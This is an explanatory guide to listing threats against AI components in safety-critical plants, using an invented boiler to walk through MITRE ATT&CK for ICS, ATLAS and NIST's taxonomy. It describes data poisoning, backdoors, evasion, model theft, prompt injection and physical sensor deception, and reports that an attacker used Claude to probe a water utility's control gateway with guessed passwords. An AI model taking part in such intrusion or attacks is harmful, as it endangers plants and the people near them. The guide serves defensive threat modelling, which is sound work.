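# How to List the Threats to AI Components in Safety-Critical Systems

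## What a threat list is, and why AI in a safety-critical system needs one

A threat list is an inventory of the ways someone could deliberately make a system do harm. Engineers who put a machine-learning model into a plant, vehicle, aircraft or medical device need such a list for the AI component. This component consists of the model and the data, software and hardware it needs to work. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or do serious physical damage.

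Engineers use the list to choose defences, since each entry points to something they could block, detect or survive. Testers use it to decide what to try before the system goes into service. The list also supports certification, in which an authority formally approves a product for use based on evidence. An attack missing from the list will probably be missing from the tests and the evidence too. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a similar use of accident scenarios in System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety analysis method. Analysts turn the scenarios into requirements, mitigations, test cases and test plans.

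Conventional controllers also need threat lists, and most of the entries still apply when a model replaces fixed rules. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) starts from this position. Nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote it for people who run operational technology, meaning the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that monitor and control a physical process. It keeps access control, auditing and encryption as defences against ordinary intrusion, and adds that an attacker can manipulate an AI system's data, model or deployment software to produce wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures.

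*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the additional risk to the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. An engineer can read and check a fixed rule, but a model learns its behaviour from training data, so someone who can change the data can change the behaviour without touching the code. Small changes to an input can also change the output. The taxonomy cites altered images that made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane. Widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers often rely on, so designers cannot prove that such attacks will fail. Most defences are used because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

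### An invented boiler

Imagine a boiler, simpler than a real one, that makes steam for a factory. A model reads the temperature, the pressure and the picture from a flame camera, sets the flow of fuel and air, and reports to an operator's screen. A separate safety system cuts off the fuel when the pressure passes a limit.

| Part | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and pressure sensors | Conditions in the boiler | Readings, to the controller |
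| Flame camera | View of the burner | Images, to the controller |
| Controller running the model | Readings and images | Fuel and air settings; status for the screen; records for the data store |
| Fuel valve and air damper | Settings from the controller | Fuel and air, to the burner |
| Operator's screen | Status from the controller | The operator's switch to manual control |
| Data store | Past readings, images and settings | Training data, to the supplier |
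| Supplier's training computer | Training data | New versions of the model, to the controller |
| Safety system | Pressure, from a sensor of its own | A command that shuts off the fuel |

The worst accidents are these:

- The boiler ruptures because the steam pressure exceeds what the vessel can bear.
- The flame goes out, fuel keeps flowing, and the unburned fuel explodes in the furnace.
- The burner gets too little air and carbon monoxide reaches people nearby.
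- Tubes overheat and burst, and steam scalds whoever is close.

The safety system directly guards only against the rupture. Real boilers have other protections, such as a device that closes the fuel valve when the flame fails. The example leaves these out to show more clearly what a single pressure limit cannot do.

This boiler is a harder case than most of those in the nine agencies' guidance, because its model acts on the process directly. CISA and its partners suggest modest uses of AI at the level of local controllers, such as spotting anomalies or balancing loads. Their worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk they give is that the owner replaces equipment too early. They urge caution when a model acts directly on the process, because trouble can escalate before the operator notices, and they advise operators to limit AI control without a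 human in the loop.

### Threats, hazards, and the line between safety and security

Suppose the boiler's controller accepts a new version of the model without checking who sent it. That is a vulnerability, which NIST's glossary defines as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The threat is that someone could send a model that keeps the air too low. An attack is someone doing so. The hazard is the resulting state, in which the boiler burns fuel with too little air.

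The *STPA Handbook* defines a hazard as a system state, or set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. A hazard therefore does not always end in an accident. If the flue is sound and the boiler house is empty, the carbon monoxide may hurt nobody. The definition also does not specify a cause, and the handbook tells analysts to word hazards so that they do not distinguish between causes. A blocked air filter would put the boiler into the same state without an attacker.

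Much official writing uses "threat" more loosely. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* lists more than twenty definitions, most of which cover any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through its information systems. The definition from NIST's guide to industrial control systems also covers harm to safety. NIST's entry for *threat source* includes situations that accidentally trigger a vulnerability, so a technician who does this by mistake counts as a threat source. For a threat list, it is more practical to limit the term to deliberate harm, because a safety-critical plant should already have a hazard analysis that covers accidents.

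The same split exists between safety and security. CISA and its partners reserve "safety" for physical safety and use "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of teaching slides on STPA, instead defines an accident broadly enough to include intentional acts, which makes security a part of safety. This broader definition is useful because one list of hazards can then serve both teams, but it can hide a difference between accidental failures and attacks. Safety engineers often assume that parts fail independently when they estimate risk, so they treat two failures in the same minute as very unlikely. That estimate is invalid if an attacker can freeze the operator's screen and falsify the camera picture at the same time.

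### Where attacks enter in the life of a model

Vassilev and colleagues divide the life of a predictive model into two stages, training and deployment. A plant needs more stages, because different people have access at different times.

During data collection, the boiler's data store accumulates months of readings, images and settings. An attacker can poison this data by adding or altering training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. An attacker may also steal it. CISA and its partners warn that centralised operational data can help an attacker design an attack with a more targeted effect on the physical system.

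The supplier then trains the model. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants at this stage, usually by poisoning. The model works normally until a particular pattern in its input triggers the response. In most versions, the attacker must influence both the training data and the later input, which makes a backdoor harder to carry out than other attacks. Outsourcing the training reduces this difficulty, because the people who control the training code can use it to plant a backdoor.

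Supply-chain tampering means altering the model, or the software around it, before it reaches the plant. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a plant may acquire an AI component without intending to. Some of these devices also need an internet connection to work. The agencies therefore tell operators to demand an inventory of the software in each product and details of where the supplier hosts its models.

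Installation adds no attacks specific to learning algorithms, but it opens new connections, and an intruder may use one to replace the model file. The guidance recommends pushing data out of the control network and giving the AI system no standing access into it. The boiler can send its records to the supplier this way, but each new version of the model still has to enter the control network.

Several kinds of attack belong to the period of use:

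- Evasion is changing the model's input so that its output is wrong, for example altering the camera picture so that a dead flame passes for a burning one.
- Model theft is copying a model, either by taking its file or by reconstructing it from its answers. The copy does no physical damage, but an attacker can rehearse on it.
- Prompt injection is placing instructions in text that a language model will process, so that the model follows them against its operator's wishes.

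The boiler's model processes no text, so prompt injection is possible only if the factory adds a language-model assistant to the operator's screen. The nine agencies place language models mostly on business networks and say that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Prompt injection matters more where models act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its taxonomy that focuses on attacks against agents.

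Retraining starts the cycle again and brings back the threat of poisoning, now through readings from the working boiler. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep updating their models with new plant data, because a model loses accuracy as the process around it changes. The advice is sensible, but each update also gives anyone who can reach a sensor another chance to alter the training data.

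### Matrices, taxonomies and catalogues

Security specialists describe an attack by its tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as gaining first access or causing the final impact. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version. For instance, phishing is a technique for gaining first access, and sending an email with a malicious attachment is a sub-technique.

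A threat matrix is a table with a column for each tactic, listing the techniques that serve it. The best-known is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013 to document what intruders did on Windows networks. MITRE has since built versions for industrial control systems (ATT&CK for ICS) and for AI (ATLAS). The columns run roughly in the order of an attack, so the format is good for tracing an attacker's route. For example, attackers must reach the camera, its cable or the network before they can falsify the boiler's camera picture, and the engineer can use the earlier columns to work out how they could get there.

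A taxonomy sorts attacks by their properties, regardless of their place in a sequence. Vassilev and colleagues classify them by the type of AI system, its life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An engineer can work through the combinations and find an attack that no one has yet recorded at a plant. A catalogue only gathers individual entries, so its value depends on who contributes. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the public site of the AI Vulnerability Database. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm and near-harm, held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026. Its contributors seldom fill in the fields for attacker intent or life-cycle stage, which a threat list would need.

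The labels overlap in practice. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page calls ATT&CK both a knowledge base and a taxonomy, and the AI Vulnerability Database has its own taxonomy. The limits of each resource's coverage matter more than its label. According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the widely used top-ten lists from the security foundation OWASP each cover only part of the problem. Cisco was presenting its own framework and had a reason to find gaps, but it is right about the NIST taxonomy at least. Vassilev and colleagues expressly leave attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to other taxonomies, and the boiler's controller is exposed to those attacks too.

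### Four places to start

An engineer with the boiler's drawings and an empty page can begin in any of four ways:

- Start from what attackers have done, and ask which of the techniques on record against industrial plants and AI systems would work here.
- Start from the known attacks on learning algorithms, and ask which of them this model's data, training and inputs would allow.
- Start from the parts of the system, and ask of every component and data flow how someone could abuse it.
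- Start from the accidents to be prevented, and work back to the commands that could cause them and the ways an attacker could bring those commands about.

Most teams could combine these methods, but time is short and the methods conflict. Their supporters disagree about how a wrong output becomes physical harm, and so about how much weight to give an attack that a separate safety system would probably stop. They also disagree about whether listing an attack should require a recorded incident, a laboratory demonstration, or only a sound argument that the attack is possible. Each group can name attacks that the others overlook, but nobody has a complete list to compare against. The authority that certifies the boiler may ask for something else.

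## Starting from what attackers have done to industrial control systems

Past attacks are a useful starting point because attackers tend to reuse what works. If most intruders reach controllers by a few familiar routes, an engineer with little time should block those routes first. MITRE built ATT&CK for ICS, its matrix for industrial control systems, on this reasoning. Alexander, Belisle and Steele (2020), in *MITRE ATT&CK® for Industrial Control Systems*, tie its entries closely to incident reports so that defenders can concentrate on the techniques they are most likely to face. They expect the tactics to change slowly because attackers' goals stay much the same across devices.

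They also write every entry from the attacker's point of view. Many security methods score the weaknesses of the defender's equipment, which can hide how an intrusion unfolds. For example, the boiler's engineers know which controller runs the burner, but an intruder has to search for it, which gives defenders a chance to catch the intruder.

*Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) uses this approach. It analyses reported attacks, identifies recurring tactics and techniques, and derives the most essential defences from them.

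### Why the office matrix was not enough

MITRE's researchers became interested in industrial plants after the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. They asked how well such attacks fitted ATT&CK for Enterprise, the existing matrix for business networks. The early stages fitted well. Industroyer, the malware behind the 2016 attack, scanned the network for useful computers much as an intruder in an office would. But it could also send commands directly to a substation's switches and circuit breakers, and the Enterprise matrix had no entry for that.

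The ICS matrix therefore starts where the office network ends. Alexander and colleagues define this boundary using the Purdue architecture, a standard model that sorts a plant's systems into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, controllers at level 1, supervisory equipment at level 2 and business systems at level 4. The ICS matrix concentrates on levels 0 to 2, which an attacker usually has to control to affect the process. Most of the boiler's parts are at these levels, but the supplier's training computer is at another company and has no level.

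The researchers settled the tactics on their third attempt. The first set ended with Disruption and Destruction, and the second with Compromise Integrity and Physical Impact. In the third, they put disabling a plant's safeguards and disturbing its process in separate columns. They credit the change to more detailed incident reports. MITRE also opened the draft to outside reviewers, and 103 people from 36 organisations had access before the public release.

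### What gets an attack into the matrix

A technique does not need a public incident behind it. Alexander and colleagues accept four kinds of evidence:

- Reported: public sources describe real attackers using the technique.
- Reported, non-public: only private sources describe its use, but the technique itself is publicly known.
- Underreported: attackers are probably using it, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share.
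- Unreported: no source describes its use, but security researchers have published it.

MITRE's staff use their discretion with the last two. Their example, PLC-Blaster, is a worm that researchers wrote for industrial controllers. Nobody had seen an attacker use it, but MITRE thought it was useful enough to attackers to consider, so the matrix is more open to research than its reputation suggests. A stricter rule would leave out a lot, because victims and investigators never publish the vast majority of the incidents they discover.

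MITRE is stricter about effects and chose its initial incidents for their impact on automation, control and safety. It therefore left out Shamoon, malware that reached the business systems of oil and gas plants but did not affect their control systems. An attack can still qualify without stopping production. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ICS ATT&CK Changelog* records the addition of the December 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites. The attackers cut communications between the grid operator and more than 30 wind and solar farms, but electricity generation and heat supply continued.

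Each technique has to be general enough to cover many manufacturers' products and specific enough to suggest a defence. Program Download, for instance, means using a controller's management interface to change the program it runs, whatever the brand. MITRE creates a separate technique only when a behaviour differs enough from existing ones, for example in the equipment it affects or how defenders would detect it. It also links techniques to assets, which are types of equipment such as an operator's screen, so an engineer can look up a piece of equipment and find the attacks that apply. Any defence MITRE recommends must be compatible with the plant's safety and availability.

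### The tactics in order

MITRE gives the ICS matrix twelve tactics:

1. Initial Access: getting into the industrial control system.
2. Execution: running code, or changing functions, parameters or data, without authorisation.
3. Persistence: keeping a foothold.
4. Privilege Escalation: gaining higher-level permissions.
5. Evasion: avoiding security defences.
6. Discovery: finding and identifying targets.
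7. Lateral Movement: moving from one system to another.
8. Collection: gathering data and knowledge about the plant.
9. Command and Control: communicating with compromised systems.
10. Inhibit Response Function: stopping safeguards and operators from responding to danger.
11. Impair Process Control: manipulating, disabling or damaging the control of the process.
12. Impact: manipulating, interrupting or destroying the control systems, their data or their surroundings.

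Two of these names can mislead. Evasion here means hiding from security tools, not altering a model's input. Collection in the Enterprise matrix is mostly about stealing data, but attackers in a plant collect data mainly to learn how the process works, which they must know before they can disturb it in a controlled way.

An attacker may skip tactics or return to them, and one technique can serve several. The last three columns matter most for safety.

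**Inhibit Response Function.** Alexander and colleagues explain this column by contrasting control equipment with safety equipment. When an ordinary controller fails, people usually notice quickly because the process goes wrong. A safety system is idle most of the time, so its failure can stay hidden until it has to act. For example, if someone disables the boiler's pressure cut-off, the boiler keeps making steam as before.

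MITRE's *Inhibit Response Function* lists 13 techniques. Several silence alarms or block messages, which stops warnings from reaching the operator or commands from reaching the equipment. Others disable a device by overloading it, restarting it or stopping its software. Activate Firmware Update Mode works because some protective devices stop monitoring the process while they wait for new firmware (their built-in low-level software), so an attacker who leaves one in this mode has switched off the protection. Attackers can also change passwords to lock out the people who would otherwise step in.

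**Impair Process Control.** This column is much shorter. MITRE's *Impair Process Control* (2018) has four techniques:

- Brute Force I/O: changing input or output values repeatedly until the process responds.
- Modify Firmware: installing malicious or vulnerable firmware on a device.
- Modify Parameter: changing a value that a control program relies on, such as how long a motor should run.
- Unauthorized Message: sending false commands to equipment, or false readings about its state.

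The results are often visible in the product or the plant, so an attacker may try to hide them. MITRE expects attackers to combine this tactic with Inhibit Response Function. That combination should worry a safety engineer most, because a wrong fuel setting, for example, is dangerous mainly when the cut-off has also failed.

The techniques in the **Impact** column are mostly consequences of an attack. Alexander and colleagues name many of them by how long the disruption lasts and whether information or control is manipulated. Denial of View is a temporary interruption, such as a boiler screen that goes blank and recovers. Loss of View is sustained, and someone has to restart the equipment or run it by hand, even though the boiler may be working normally. Manipulation of View means the screen shows a false state, such as a steady flame after the burner has gone out. Denial, Loss and Manipulation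 of Control are named the same way.

The 12 techniques in MITRE's *Impact* include Loss of Safety, which means an attacker has compromised the functions that keep a process safe when conditions become dangerous. Loss of Protection is similar but applies to the functions that limit the effects of faults. Damage to Property covers broken equipment and harm to the surroundings, whether or not the attacker intended it. Security software may not detect such damage, so Alexander and colleagues suggest also monitoring the condition of the equipment.

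The Impact column of ATT&CK for ICS has no separate entry for injury or death. The nearest entries are Loss of Safety and Loss of Protection. WaterISAC's *MITRE Releases ATT&CKTM for ICS as Common Lexicon*, an announcement to water companies, named harm to people among the attackers' goals behind the matrix. An engineer still has to work out who would be near the boiler and what would happen to them.

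### Reading the columns through the Triton attack

In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. Triton worked on one product line, Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. The Council on Foreign Relations lists Saudi Arabia as the suspected victim and Russia as the suspected sponsor. According to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, US authorities have charged a man from TsNIIKhM, a Russian research institute, as a co-conspirator.

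MITRE's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack* maps what the attackers did, and MITRE's *Triton* (2019) maps what the malware could do. Together they give roughly this sequence:

1. **Collection.** The attackers changed the phone numbers on certain accounts and used them to capture login codes sent by text message.
2. **Initial Access and Lateral Movement.** They entered the control network with valid accounts, through remote-desktop machines and badly configured firewalls.
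3. **Discovery and Collection.** The malware could search the network for Triconex controllers and check what mode they were in.
4. **Privilege Escalation and Evasion.** It exploited an unknown flaw to gain full privileges on a controller, and turned off a check that might have revealed the change.
5. **Inhibit Response Function.** It could alter the firmware while the controller was running.
6. **Impair Process Control.** The attackers sent the safety controllers unauthorised commands.
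7. **Impact.** A fault in the malware tripped a controller into its safe state and shut the plant down for more than a week.

The shutdown led to the discovery of the attack. MITRE records the shutdown as Loss of Productivity and Revenue. It lists Loss of Safety only on its page for the malware, because Triton could have reprogrammed the safety system to let a dangerous condition continue. The attackers could also have used the plant's ordinary controls to create that condition. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers can reach and alter a safety controller, but weaker evidence that they can do so without triggering a shutdown.

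Most of the sequence took place on ordinary computers, which is typical of this group. In one of its intrusions, according to Google Cloud, the attackers were in the victim's networks for almost a year before they reached the workstation used to program the safety system. They put most of their effort into getting from the office network to the control network and showed little interest in the files they came across.

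The engineer goes through a column one entry at a time, asking whether the boiler is vulnerable to it. For Modify Firmware, that means asking whether anyone could change the safety system's firmware over a network. If the cut-off is a simple pressure switch with no software, the engineer can strike out the entry and record why. If the supplier maintains the cut-off remotely, the entry stays, and the earlier columns help show how an intruder might get onto the supplier's connection.

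But an engineer who read only the column about safeguards, Inhibit Response Function, would miss a step in the Triton attack. The attackers also loaded several rounds of new control logic onto the safety controllers, which MITRE records as Program Download. Alexander and colleagues gave that technique as an example of Inhibit Response Function in 2020, but MITRE's current column no longer contains it.

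### The current matrix and its AI entries

The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 12 tactics, 78 techniques, 26 sub-techniques and 18 assets in version 20 of the ICS matrix. The first public version, six years earlier, had more than eighty techniques. The number has fallen slightly, partly because version 19 introduced sub-techniques and turned nine older techniques into them, according to the April edition of *Updates* (2026).

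The matrix is based on few recorded attacks. MITRE links it to 10 campaigns, or sets of related intrusions, compared with 57 for the Enterprise matrix. Few of the attackers that MITRE was tracking in 2020 had managed to disrupt an industrial process directly. A technique's absence from the matrix is therefore weak evidence that it would not work.

Version 20 added techniques that involve AI, but MITRE put them in the Enterprise matrix. The ICS matrix gained techniques for execution and for command and control. MITRE also added campaigns for attacks on US water utilities and for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Both campaigns are probably in the ICS matrix, because the number of ICS campaigns has risen from eight to ten since April, while the number of Enterprise campaigns has risen by only one.

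The water campaign may include the coordinated attacks of summer 2026. These had affected utilities in at least 12 states by 4 August, according to a news report cited in Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026). The Mexican breach probably includes an intrusion at a water utility in January 2026, which the industrial security company Dragos investigated. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attacker who used two AI models, with Anthropic's Claude doing most of the technical work. The models quickly applied techniques that were mostly well documented. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Claude found a gateway to the utility's control systems and tried likely passwords on it, but failed to get in.

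The attacker in that intrusion used AI as a tool. The boiler's engineer also needs to know how someone could attack the boiler's own model, and the ICS matrix appears not to cover such attacks. None of the techniques under Inhibit Response Function, Impair Process Control or Impact concerns an AI model. Neither do the 11 Collection techniques in Glexia's June 2026 copy, *MITRE ATT&CK® Matrix*. MITRE records attacks on AI in a separate matrix, ATLAS.

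### What the matrix finds on the boiler

The engineer can still apply the ICS matrix by treating the model as ordinary software that reads inputs and sends commands. This produces a useful list:

| Tactic | Technique | On the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Remote Services | An intruder enters through the connection that delivers new versions of the model |
| Inhibit Response Function | Modify Firmware | The safety system ignores its pressure limit, and the vessel can rupture |
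| Inhibit Response Function | Block Operational Technology Message | The command to shut off the fuel never reaches the valve |
| Inhibit Response Function | Alarm Suppression | The operator gets no warning and does not switch to manual control |
| Impair Process Control | Unauthorized Message (command) | A false setting closes the air damper while fuel flows, and the burner makes carbon monoxide |
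| Impair Process Control | Unauthorized Message (reading) | A false low temperature makes the controller add fuel until the tubes overheat |
| Impact | Manipulation of View | The screen shows a flame after the burner has gone out, and unburned fuel collects |
| Impact | Theft of Operational Information | An intruder copies the readings and settings in the data store |

Replacing the model file would come under Program Download. These attacks belong near the top of the list, because someone who can command the damper directly doesn't need to fool the model. They also cover all four of the boiler's worst accidents, although the engineer has added the physical consequences, which MITRE's entries describe only in general terms.

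The matrix omits attacks that depend on how a model learns and interprets its inputs. Suppose an attacker poisons the data store, and the supplier trains a new version of the model on the altered readings. The supplier then sends that version by the proper route, so the controller correctly accepts it. The matrix can describe the break-in at the data store, but it has no technique for a controller that misbehaves because of what its model learned.

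Evasion in the machine-learning sense also fits poorly. If an attacker makes a dead burner look lit, the flame camera is still working and its picture is genuine. The model then outputs a command for more fuel, which the right controller sends over the right cable, so a defender looking for unauthorised messages would find none. Model theft is a partial gap, since Theft of Operational Information could be stretched to cover a copied model file but hardly a reconstructed model.

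Alexander and colleagues offer a way to go beyond past attacks, which they call failure scenario development. Engineers take accidents and equipment failures that had no attacker, then ask how someone could cause the same result. A boiler owner might start from a day when the flame went out but a faulty detector reported it as burning. In the ICS matrix, the engineer could find ways to repeat the failure, such as forging a reading or tampering with the detector. The engineer would have to look elsewhere for the idea that someone could teach the model to mistake a dark furnace for a lit one.

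## Extending the record of attacks to AI with ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's matrix of attacks on AI. It has the same layout as ATT&CK, and MITRE adds case studies and recommended defences. According to a MITRE fact sheet, ATLAS draws on attacks observed in the real world and on realistic demonstrations by AI red teams, which attack a system with permission in order to test it. The demonstrations are probably more useful to the boiler's engineer, because they include attacks on cameras.

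### From 13 case studies to 57

MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors began the project in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security-training company CyberDefenders. The guide opens with an exercise from the same year, in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources automatically. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Because the team never touched the model's code, a matrix of intrusions into computers covered little of the attack's central steps.

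The project relaunched as ATLAS in June 2021. MITRE (2021) imported 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK for Enterprise, along with several techniques that appeared in the case studies. It has grown a lot since then:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| February 2026 (5.4.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
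| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | about 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The February figures, from LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS*, are probably a little low. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, released three months earlier, and reports that version 5.4.0 added more.

The May figures are from CyberDefenders. In August, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gave the same number of case studies, along with 35 recommended defences and 170 techniques. The technique count evidently includes sub-techniques. MITRE has released at least one later version, 2026.07, but its data file has the same last-modified date as the May release, so the counts probably did not change.

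In that file, MITRE (2026) also gives the date it created each tactic. The dates suggest that MITRE cut the list to 12 tactics in early 2022 and later restored four: Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in 2023, Command and Control in 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. All four describe ordinary intrusion, which matters more when a model runs inside a larger network than when researchers test it alone.

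### The two tactics that ATT&CK lacks

ATLAS links 14 of its 16 current tactics to a matching tactic in ATT&CK for Enterprise. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

**AI Model Access** means gaining some level of access to the model. An ordinary intruder who takes over a computer usually gets the software on it as well. With a model, someone can have a useful degree of access without taking over any computer, and the degree determines which attacks are possible. MITRE's definition covers a wide range, which looks like this on the boiler:

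- Full knowledge of the model's internals: the supplier's staff have this, as does anyone who breaks into the training computer.
- Queries over a network: nobody should have this, unless the supplier keeps a copy online for testing.
- Indirect use through a product: an operator can watch how the fuel setting responds when the factory draws more steam.
- The place where the data comes from: anyone who can stand next to the flame camera has this.

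An engineer could make the same list for every person and company that deals with the boiler. It would probably include people who are not on an access-control list, such as a cleaner or a visiting contractor.

In **AI Attack Staging**, the attacker prepares the attack on the model. They might train a proxy model to rehearse on, poison the target model, or design inputs that will mislead it. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent. For example, someone who has copied the boiler's data store can train a proxy on their own computer without setting off any alarm at the factory. The owner has to protect the data beforehand or limit what a wrong output can do afterwards.

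CyberDefenders describes these two tactics as the part of an attack that a threat model of computers and networks cannot show. This is mostly right, but ATLAS also lists AI-specific attacks under the tactics it shares with ATT&CK. For example, Persistence includes leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model. This gives the engineer an entry for the poisoned data store, which had none in the industrial matrix.

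Defense Evasion in ATLAS means avoiding AI-enabled security software, such as a malware detector. The technique for fooling the flame camera's model is instead called Evade AI Model. EC-Council lists it under Initial Access, but the attacker could also use it as the final step of an attack.

### Reaching a model through its physical surroundings

Physical Environment Access is the technique under AI Model Access that matters most for a plant or vehicle. If a model uses data from the real world, an attacker can influence it by reaching the place where a sensor collects the data. MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* adds that the attacker can then adapt attacks designed for digital access. Passwords and firewalls do not stop an attacker from changing the scene in front of a camera.

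The attacker may need to make or buy something to put there. ATLAS has a confusingly named sub-technique for this. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* covers both objects that mislead the model, such as patterned stickers, disguises and decoys, and tools that degrade the sensor, such as laser pointers and light bulbs. The difference matters on the boiler because glare can produce an image so poor that the controller could reject it as a camera fault, whereas a good decoy produces a clear image of the wrong thing.

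*Physical Environment Access*, an ATLAS entry that PromptRiskDB republishes from MITRE's data, recommends one defence, which is to use several kinds of sensor. If the boiler had an ultraviolet flame detector as well as a camera, an attacker would have to deceive both. This helps only if the controller does something safe when the two disagree.

The evidence behind the entry is old and has little to do with industry. PromptRiskDB lists two case studies, from January 2020 and January 2021, and both were exercises. In the later one, Microsoft researchers found 54 mobile apps whose models were vulnerable to a backdoor, including apps that recognise banknotes and faces. The earlier one is more similar to the problem with the boiler.

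### A camera attack, step by step

An ATLAS case study records the attacker, the target and whether the event was an incident or an exercise. It then breaks the attack into steps, each with a tactic, a technique and a short description. In the 2020 exercise, MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face-identification service to make it mistake one person for another.

PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* divides the attack into ten steps:

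| Tactic | Steps | Known details |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1 | |
| Initial Access | 1 | The team used a valid account to reach the service and its programming interface |
| Discovery | 1 | |
| Resource Development | 2 | |
| AI Model Access | 2 | One step was Physical Environment Access |
| AI Attack Staging | 2 | The team used a proxy model to design a visual pattern for use in the real world |
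| Impact | 1 | The service misidentified people as the team intended |

Because the pattern had to work in front of a real camera, the team designed it with a method called expectation over transformation, which keeps a pattern effective when the angle or lighting changes.

Four of the ten steps belong to the two AI-specific tactics. The other six have familiar names, and an owner could interrupt some of them with ordinary defences, such as checking who opens an account. The format's main advantage over a research paper is that it records these steps too, whereas a paper might describe the pattern in detail without explaining how the attacker opened the account.

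The record ends when the service misidentifies the face and does not cover what follows, such as a door opening or a guard letting someone in. That may be enough for a company that sells face identification, but the boiler's engineer also needs to know what the controller does after an error.

### How ATLAS records harm to people

MITRE ATLAS includes a technique for consequences outside the system, *External Harms*, which covers harm to the organisation, its users or the general public. The two sub-techniques closest to physical injury are User Harm and Societal Harm.

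MITRE's *User Harm* covers "a variety of harm types including financial and reputational" to individual victims. This could include a burn or a broken leg, but the definition does not mention injury. MITRE's example of *Societal Harm* is children seeing vulgar content. An engineer could record a scalded operator under User Harm and carbon monoxide in the next building under Societal Harm, but neither entry would help much to work out how the injury could happen or to distinguish a minor burn from several deaths.

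These harms include no equivalent of the industrial matrix's Loss of Safety, which at least points the engineer to the protective equipment. The engineer should therefore take the physical consequences from the boiler's list of accidents.

### What MITRE has added since 2025

Most of the recent additions to ATLAS that MITRE has described concern language models and agents. MITRE's September 2025 notes list 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, all about these systems. They include poisoning an agent's memory and extracting passwords from documents that a language model can search. MITRE developed them with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents.

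Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024, made a larger set of additions to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They identify agents and language models as the area of expansion. The project also produced scripts for rehearsing attacks, starting with prompt injection against companies' chatbots.

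An exact share is not possible to calculate because the two batches may overlap and Cunningham and Dotter do not give a breakdown of theirs. Neither announcement includes a new technique for sensors or physical control. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS also has no case study for Physical Environment Access later than January 2021, although ATLAS as a whole grew from 13 case studies to 57.

The emphasis makes sense, partly because anyone on the internet can try to attack a public chatbot, while far fewer people can get near a flame camera. CyberDefenders also argues that attacks on agents can do more harm, because a fooled classifier only returns a wrong label, while a fooled agent can send an email or run code. That is true when the classifier's label goes to a person, but a model connected to a fuel valve can act directly, as an agent can, even if it processes no text.

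The engineer doesn't have to read every entry, because MITRE now labels many techniques by the type of AI they apply to: predictive, generative or agentic. The boiler's model is predictive, so entries labelled only for the other types can wait until the factory installs an assistant or an agent. Some entries, such as searching for an organisation's published research, are labelled Enterprise instead, and the engineer still needs to check these.

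### Does ATLAS reflect the contributors more than the danger?

MITRE depends on outsiders for much of ATLAS, and they submit what they work on. Zenity reports that its researchers also contributed substantially to the first update of 2026, which expanded the coverage of agents. Trend Micro, another security company, submitted a case study about poisoning a model in a cloud container, a package of software ready to run. Its researchers had found more than 8,000 exposed registries where organisations store such containers, and outsiders could make changes to 70% of them. The boiler's supplier may well use a registry like this, so a contribution from the cloud business can still matter to a plant, although it does not make up for missing work on sensors.

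Sixteen organisations participated in Secure AI. Five were banks, and several others sell security products or IT services. Safety-critical industries had some representation from Siemens, which makes industrial controllers, and HCA Healthcare, which runs hospitals, but no carmaker, aircraft manufacturer or electricity company took part.

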